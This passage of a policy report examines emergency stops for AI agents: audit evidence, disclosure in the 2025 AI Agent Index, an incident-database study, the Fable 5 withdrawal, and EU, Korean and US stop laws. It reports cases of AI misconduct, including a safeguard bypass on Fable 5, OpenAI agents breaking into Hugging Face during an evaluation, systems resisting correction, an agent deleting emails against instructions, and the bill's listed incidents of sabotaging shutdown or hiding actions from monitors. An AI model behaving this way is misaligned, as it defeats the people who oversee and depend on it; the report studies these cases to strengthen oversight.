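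- Raw records of recent drills, including failed ones, with matching records from the outside services.
- The name of every agent that did not confirm a stop, and what staff did about it.
- A log of changes to the gateway, tools and permissions since the last complete test.
- Reviews of real stops that show which mechanism worked.

The auditor should check at least one past stop against the raw data, because Salem's computers had recorded a failure that its staff missed. The auditor could also pick an agent at random and ask the staff on duty to stop it.

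A test record with no failures deserves some suspicion. If a firm has 50 gateways and assumes that each develops 0.2 hidden failures a year, its tests should find about ten failures a year. If they have found none, the gateways may be much more reliable than the firm assumed, or the tests may be unable to detect a failure.

### What agent makers disclose

Buyers can find out much less from public documents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the makers of 30 prominent agents had published by the end of 2025, with 45 fields for each agent, including one for emergency stops. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents) had no documented stop, although they can work without supervision. Some business platforms could only stop all agents at once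 or withdraw the whole deployment, so a customer with one faulty agent would have to stop the good ones too.

A documented stop may be only a button for the user. The entry for Claude Code, the best-documented agent in the Index, reads "User can pause/stop the agent at any time." A buyer cannot tell from this what happens to commands already running or whether anyone has measured how long a stop takes. Staufer and colleagues did not test any of the stops.

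Safety information in general was sparse. Of the 240 entries on safety and evaluation (eight for each agent), 135 had no public information.

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
| Business platforms | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat agents | 42 of 96 (44%) |

For 25 of the agents, the makers published no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. Some makers may run tests they don't publish. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The gaps are largest for business platforms, the type of product a firm would be likely to use to pay invoices, so a buyer would have to make test results a condition of the contract.

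The project does not appear to have released a later edition. Its website, AI Agent Index (2025), still presents the 2025 edition, which is almost a year old and leaves out products released since. The 2024 edition used different criteria for choosing agents, so comparing the two does not show whether disclosure has improved.

### Stops in 1,213 incidents

Incident reports also show whether anyone or anything stopped a system that was doing harm. Perez studied the 1,480 incidents listed in May 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms. Perez used 80 of them to develop a coding scheme and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, apply it to the other 1,400. Each model read the database's summary and up to eight reports on each incident, without access to the other's answers. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental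 to the harm, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, something did.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by a private organization, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

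Built-in technical stops, which come closest to a kill switch, were the rarest. They account for 13% of all stops.

The 80% figure is not a probability of failure on demand, because in many of the incidents nobody had a stop to use. It probably also overstates how often harmful systems keep running, because the database contains only reported incidents and news outlets seldom cover a stop that prevents harm. Visible harms such as deepfakes are more likely to enter the database than faults inside a firm. Half of the incidents date from 2024 or later.

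Deciding what counts as a stop is also hard. In 2016 a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already done. Yet Perez does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash in 2018.

The two models often disagreed, especially about whether a stop would have been possible.

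| Question | Same answer | Agreement beyond chance (0 = none, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI central to the harm? | 91% | 0.47 |
| What, if anything, stopped the system? | 80% | 0.46 |
| Could something have stopped it? | 60% | 0.32 |

Perez settled some disagreements personally and the rest by rules fixed in advance. When the rules left a case open, Perez decided it against the study's own argument, counting it as a stop if one model had found one. Deciding those cases the other way raises the share of incidents without a stop to about 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share is 82.6%. Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen for their difficulty or importance, and changed the coding of five.

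### What was missing when nothing stopped the system

Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running. All of the incidents could have been stopped in principle. In 340 cases a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632 a stop was possible but not in place, and Perez classified 506 of these gaps as legal or institutional and 126 as technical.

A legal gap means that it was technically possible to stop the system, but nobody had the authority to do so or to make someone else do it. US courts kept using COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, for years after its errors and racial disparities had become public, and no institution was responsible for suspending it. A technical gap means that the stop had not yet been built. When a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck in 2016, no existing system could have recognized the danger in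 time.

The finding that most gaps are legal depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez's scheme counts harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap because the main thing missing is a duty to remove it. Perez acknowledges that some readers would classify many of these cases as technical, because nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. The rule appears in both models' stated reasons for 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting those 249 as technical would reverse the result, to 257 legal gaps and 375 technical ones.

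The pattern is very different for agents, few of which cause harm by spreading content.

| Kind of system | Legal gaps | Technical gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a person's decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |

Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision. By this definition, 120 incidents were agentic. Something stopped the system in 32% of them, compared with 18% of non-agentic incidents, though autonomy was among the hardest things for the models to classify. Perez had not planned the breakdown of gaps by autonomy and presents it as exploratory.

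The definition also includes vehicles and robots, which differ from the kind of agent a firm connects to its bank account. Of the 30 technical gaps among agentic systems, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. A stop for a car has to detect a hazard within seconds and bring the car to rest safely, whereas a gateway can hold a payment for an hour. The evidence that agents mostly lack the technical means to stop is therefore much stronger for vehicles and robots than for an invoice agent.

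Among the agentic incidents, too, an unused stop was more common than a missing one. Nothing stopped the system in 82 of them. In 47 of those, a stop was available but nobody used it, and in the other 35 there was no stop. The count of 47 may be somewhat high, because Perez's rules put many doubtful cases in that group. If it is roughly right, drills that include the people who would order the stop matter at least as much as better switches.

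Perez found only two systems in the whole set of incidents that resisted a stop: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, whose operators could not at first correct its unprompted political remarks in 2025. The data end two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and few of the incidents involve software agents, so the low count is weak evidence about how current agents would respond to a stop.

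## Who may order a stop and what the law requires

The party that can stop an agent often has no authority to order the stop. A cloud company can switch off the servers that run a model, but its contract may not allow it to. A government may have the authority to order a model's withdrawal, but it depends on the developer to carry out the order.

Perez separates the technical question of what engineers can interrupt from three legal ones: who may stop what, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. Lawmakers settled such questions long ago for some machines. In 1893, Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the locomotive engineer could control a train's speed. For AI, Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping.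 None fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's actions in June 2026 showed what can happen without such rules. Anthropic had built a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and offered it in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Claude Fable 5, the public version, used classifiers (programs that sort requests) to divert questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

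Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them get the model to identify vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. After the government learned of this, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who work at Anthropic. Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it withdrew the models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to act, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites.

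| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department issues its directive, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| June 26 | The *New York Times* reports that the government has loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Anthropic announces the return of Fable 5 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 is available worldwide again |

The government ordered a narrow stop that was not aimed at US users, but Anthropic could only impose a broader one. A US firm whose invoice agent ran on Fable 5 would therefore have lost its model that day. The firm's gateway and bank credentials would still have worked, so payments the agent had already issued would have gone through.

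Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government has not published the directive, stated its legal basis or disclosed a specific national-security finding. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, and officials may have had evidence they could not share, so outsiders cannot tell which side was right about the risk.

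The models came back in stages, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Perez thinks existing AI-stop provisions almost entirely omit this kind of gradual, evidence-based return.

Executive Order 14,409 on AI, which President Trump signed a week before the directive, did not supply the directive's legal basis. The order recognizes the risks of advanced models and agents, but it does not specify who may halt a deployment, and it disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, though under protest. According to Perez, the government's leverage rested on voluntary agreements.

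### Who must be able to stop a system

The European Union's AI Act puts the main duty on providers of "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14(4)(e), providers must, to the extent appropriate and proportionate, build these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can intervene or interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

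The Act does not define a safe state, set a time limit for the halt, or specify what should happen to actions already under way. Its stop requirement applies only to high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices is not on the high-risk list, so the Act does not require a stop button for it.

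Under the timetable adopted in 2024, Articles 14 and 26 apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Deployers can find the dates in force in the consolidated text. The 2024 timetable also set August 2, 2026 for the part of the Act that contains the authorities' powers under Articles 79 and 93, which is separate from the part containing Articles 14 and 26.

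In the United States, Congress has not passed any law that requires a stop. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. A company would be covered if it met three conditions:

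- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It makes the technology available to others, for example as a hosted service.
- With its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The firm with the invoice agent would not be covered, because it uses the model but doesn't offer it to anyone else. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget expects the revenue threshold to exclude everyday deployers. The threshold may also exclude new models, if "the technology" means a single model. Under that reading, Anthropic would not have been covered for Fable 5 until 2027 at the earliest, because it released the model in June 2026 and so earned nothing from it in 2025. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could close this gap, because the bill requires it to update the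 definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. All four controls work at the developer's end, so a deployer would still need its own gateway.

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office also lists the ability to throttle, or slow down, a system. The bill itself requires CISA only to consider throttling when it writes the rules, along with other measures such as disabling a single capability and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

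The bill does not require companies to test their stops. It would excuse a violation caused by a technical defect if the company fixed the defect within 30 days of finding it. That is reasonable for a company that looks for defects, but a company that never tested its stop might not find the defect until an emergency.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked a state agency for recommendations on several changes to the law. One was a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with an independent organization continually verifying that it works. The order does not require any company to build one. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived part of SB 1047, a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full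 shutdown".

The agency's recommendations appeared on November 18. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models. Under the September order, the agency has until May 2027 to publish how organizations can apply to become independent verifiers.

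### What developers have promised

Developers' safety frameworks mostly set conditions for releasing a model and give less detail about stopping one already in use. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went further by requiring the company to withdraw a deployed model that had crossed a capability threshold if it could not adequately protect the model, and to replace it with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

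Such commitments leave the decision with the developer, which chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and can rewrite the framework. Their thresholds measure what a model can do, so they would not detect a single malfunctioning agent, the problem a deployer is more likely to need help with. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories and coordinating checks on new capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan. Perez notes that these proposals address the pace of development but not how to stop a system that is already running.

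A deployer can get firmer commitments through a contract. The lawyer told TechTarget that some companies already add clauses similar to a kill switch to their AI vendor contracts. For the invoice agent, a useful clause would name the employees who may order the vendor to suspend the firm's account. It would also set a time limit and require the vendor to keep the logs and warn the firm if a government order is about to cut off the model.

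### Who may order a stop

Under EU law, the deployer must act first. Article 26(5) requires the deployer of a high-risk system to suspend use and to inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer does not need anyone's permission to suspend use. A firm that runs a hiring agent therefore needs an employee who is authorized to suspend it.

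Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, national market surveillance authorities, which also police unsafe consumer products, evaluate an AI system when they have sufficient reason to suspect it poses a risk. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority requires the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict the system itself.

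The Act defines a withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, so existing customers' copies keep running. A recall includes taking a system out of service or disabling it for deployers who already have it. This procedure suits a defective product line better than an emergency. Only a recall would help with an agent that is doing harm now, and even then 15 working days is far too long.

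Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, such as those behind most agents. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply with the request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Korean law also includes an "emergency shutdown", as Perez notes. Under the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of a central government agency may ask a company to shut down a service to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body, and the company must comply unless it has a good reason not to. Vietnam's AI law lets the authorities have a system suspended after a serious incident.

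The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, order a stop. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their approval or a court's. The action ordered would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

| Law or proposal | Who may order a stop | Which systems | Status |
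|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National market surveillance authorities | AI systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Law |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | General-purpose models | Law |
| Korean framework act | Heads of central government agencies | Intelligent information services | Law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | US Secretary of Homeland Security | The most expensive models of large companies | Bill |
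| California recommendations | The state | Dangerous models, in an emergency | Proposal |

The House bill, H.R. 9917, dates from July 23, 2026. In a statement of August 6, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu argued that continuing break-ins by AI agents made the bill urgent. It was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Feldgoise and colleagues point to two other federal proposals for AI kill switches, Senate bill 5417 and a bill from Representative Kean.

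California may act sooner. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The recommendations give the state no power to order a stop until the legislature acts.

### What evidence an order needs

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The House bill lists four kinds:

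- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment, by the system, of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

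The second kind has a high threshold, but the fourth has a very low one. For example, an agent deleted emails in February 2026 that its owner had told it to leave alone, and an official could argue that it was pursuing an unintended goal. The bill gives more serious examples, such as disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting or gaining unauthorized access to the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But it introduces them with the word "including", so they do not clearly limit the definition. The main protection against overreaction would then be the requirement that the response be proportionate.

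Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to two events of the summer, the Fable 5 withdrawal and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The bill probably would not have covered either when it mattered. The definitions of all four kinds of incident exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation, so OpenAI could have claimed the exclusion, though the government could have replied that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment. In addition, at least one of the models was unreleased, and the bill covers technology that a company makes available to others.

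The Fable 5 case fits even less well. Researchers had demonstrated a way past the safeguards, but as far as the public record shows, the model had not caused damage on the bill's scale, concealed anything or resisted a shutdown. A model that helps a user who has tricked it might count as acting against its developer's instructions. But if the only evidence came from researchers' tests, the exclusion for testing could apply again. Congress could resolve both doubts by covering test systems that escape and by stating whether a serious bypass is grounds for an order.

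Officials would also depend on the company for most of their information. The bill gives a company 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. An agent fleet that takes 600 actions a minute would take almost 13 million in that time. The Secretary could subpoena documents and testimony, but only after learning that there was something to investigate.

The EU sets different standards of evidence for its two powers. Under Article 79, a national authority needs "sufficient reason" to open an evaluation and must find a breach before it requires corrective action. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. These standards protect companies from hasty orders, but an agent can do harm long before an evaluation of a complex model is finished.

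### Appeals and penalties

A company subject to an order under the House bill would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days from the order's issue to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it. The bill does not suspend the order during that review, though the court presumably could.

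Putting the stop before the appeal makes sense in a real emergency, but a mistaken order would be expensive. A company that earns $10 billion a year from a model would lose about $190 million in the seven days that a request for reconsideration can take. Its customers would also lose money, and the bill gives them no right of appeal.

Under EU market surveillance law, an authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to be heard before imposing a measure, unless the matter is too urgent to allow it.

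During a stop, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would then check compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic review. This procedure is better than the one in June 2026 because it produces evidence that the stop worked and lets investigators study the model afterward. But it does not cover deployers' records, and deployers' gateways would hold the best evidence of what an agent did with its tools.

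Companies would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. The larger penalty adds up to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earns more than that from a model could pay the maximum every day out of that income. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company would find a court order to stop harder to treat as a business expense than a penalty.

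The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting it. After the Fable 5 directive, the government and Anthropic had to work out the terms of a return while customers waited. An order could instead expire after, say, ten days unless the Secretary renewed it with new evidence. The government would then have to justify a long stop, but a dangerous model could come back if officials missed the deadline.

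### When a person must approve first

Laws on AI rarely require human sign-off on a particular action. The clearest exception is Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, which applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, although false matches in these areas can be among the most harmful.

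For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, disregard its output and stop it. It doesn't require them to approve each decision. The Act also expects overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but experiments with warnings suggest that awareness alone does little to help people catch an agent's mistakes.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Under the first two, the person can still demand that a human intervene, but that usually happens after the decision. Because the rule protects individuals, it covers an agent that rejects people's loan applications but normally not one that pays a supplier company.

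The AI Kill Switch Act covers stops but does not require sign-off on any action. The firm, its bank and its auditors therefore decide whether a person has to approve the invoice agent's $40,000 payment.

### Should a government have this power?

The argument for public authority begins with developers' incentives. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown disrupts operations and puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. The managers who would face those consequences also judge whether the danger is serious enough to justify a shutdown. Companies do sometimes act against their short-term interest, since private organizations stopped more harmful systems than government agencies did in Perez's incident data. But these voluntary stops do not show what happens when a company refuses.

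Much of the industry accepts some form of requirement. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has suggested mandatory kill switches, and Anthropic objected in June to the process rather than to the power itself. A poll by the AI Policy Institute, cited by Lieu's office, found that 86% of voters support requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Supporting that requirement is different from supporting an official's authority to order a shutdown, since a legislature could require companies to build and test a shutdown mechanism without giving the government authority to use it.

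Supporters also argue that an official with clear authority can act faster than a court or a negotiation, which is true once the official knows about the danger. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the break-in by OpenAI's agents without knowing its source, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A government that relied on OpenAI's reports could not have identified the source any sooner. Public authority is most useful when the danger is already known and the company disputes it or delays. If an agent can empty a bank account in minutes, only the deployer can halt it in time.

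However, critics can object that an official could misuse this power by stopping a model to punish the company that makes it or to favor a competitor. If the order is unpublished and has no stated legal basis, the public can't tell whether this has happened. The House bill would improve on the June directive by defining the grounds for a stop, requiring a report to Congress and providing for court review. But its definition of a loss-of-control scenario is broad enough to cover minor misbehavior, and the bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from disclosure laws. A narrower definition and a published summary of each order would make misuse easier to detect.

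The evidence in an emergency will usually be weak. As Mark Nitzberg pointed out to Hall, people may have to decide before they have all the information. To justify a stop, the probability that the danger is real has to exceed C/(C + H), as with a monitor's alarms, where C is the cost of a mistaken stop and H is the harm that a stop would prevent. Suppose H is $1 billion. If wrongly suspending one customer's account costs $10,000, a probability of 0.001% is enough. If wrongly withdrawing the model from every customer costs $100 million, the probability has to be about 9%.

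This is a strong reason to prefer graduated powers, but they work only if companies can carry out narrow orders. The evidence in June may have justified restricting some users but been too weak to justify the worldwide withdrawal that followed. An authority should therefore find out in advance what each company can suspend separately. The ability to suspend a single account, which the House bill requires, would not have been enough to restrict only foreigners, because Anthropic did not know which accounts belonged to them.

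A broad stop also harms people who depend on the model. Hospitals, banks and utilities may use it through other companies' products without ever having asked those companies about the underlying model. The House bill requires CISA to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but users might receive notice of a particular order only after losing access. Backup models reduce the harm but also weaken the stop, because an agent with a faulty plan or a malicious instruction in its notes may carry on with the backup. A deployer should hold such an agent at its gateway before switching models.

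An order to a developer cannot stop some models, because other people already have copies, and a foreign operator may ignore a US official. The German broadcaster DW says that even if the House bill becomes law, it will rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Supporters can reply that many of the most capable models run on servers that their developers control or rent, so an order to a few companies would cover a large part of the risk, but this argument weakens as freely available models improve.

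Perez proposes spreading the duty and the authority more widely. Anyone who controls a place where an agent can be stopped would have to maintain the ability to stop it there. Public authorities would have emergency power over infrastructure such as cloud services. They and independent evaluators would also have an enforceable right to the evidence on which a stop depends. Perez also wants safeguards in case a stop fails, including fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

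An order to a cloud company could stop an agent whose developer is unknown, abroad or unwilling to help. But the company may know only which machines a customer rents, not which agent runs on them, so it might have to shut down everything in the account. Ordering an infrastructure shutdown therefore requires stronger evidence than ordering a stop to a single agent. It also requires a list of essential services that the operator must move elsewhere before cutting the connection.
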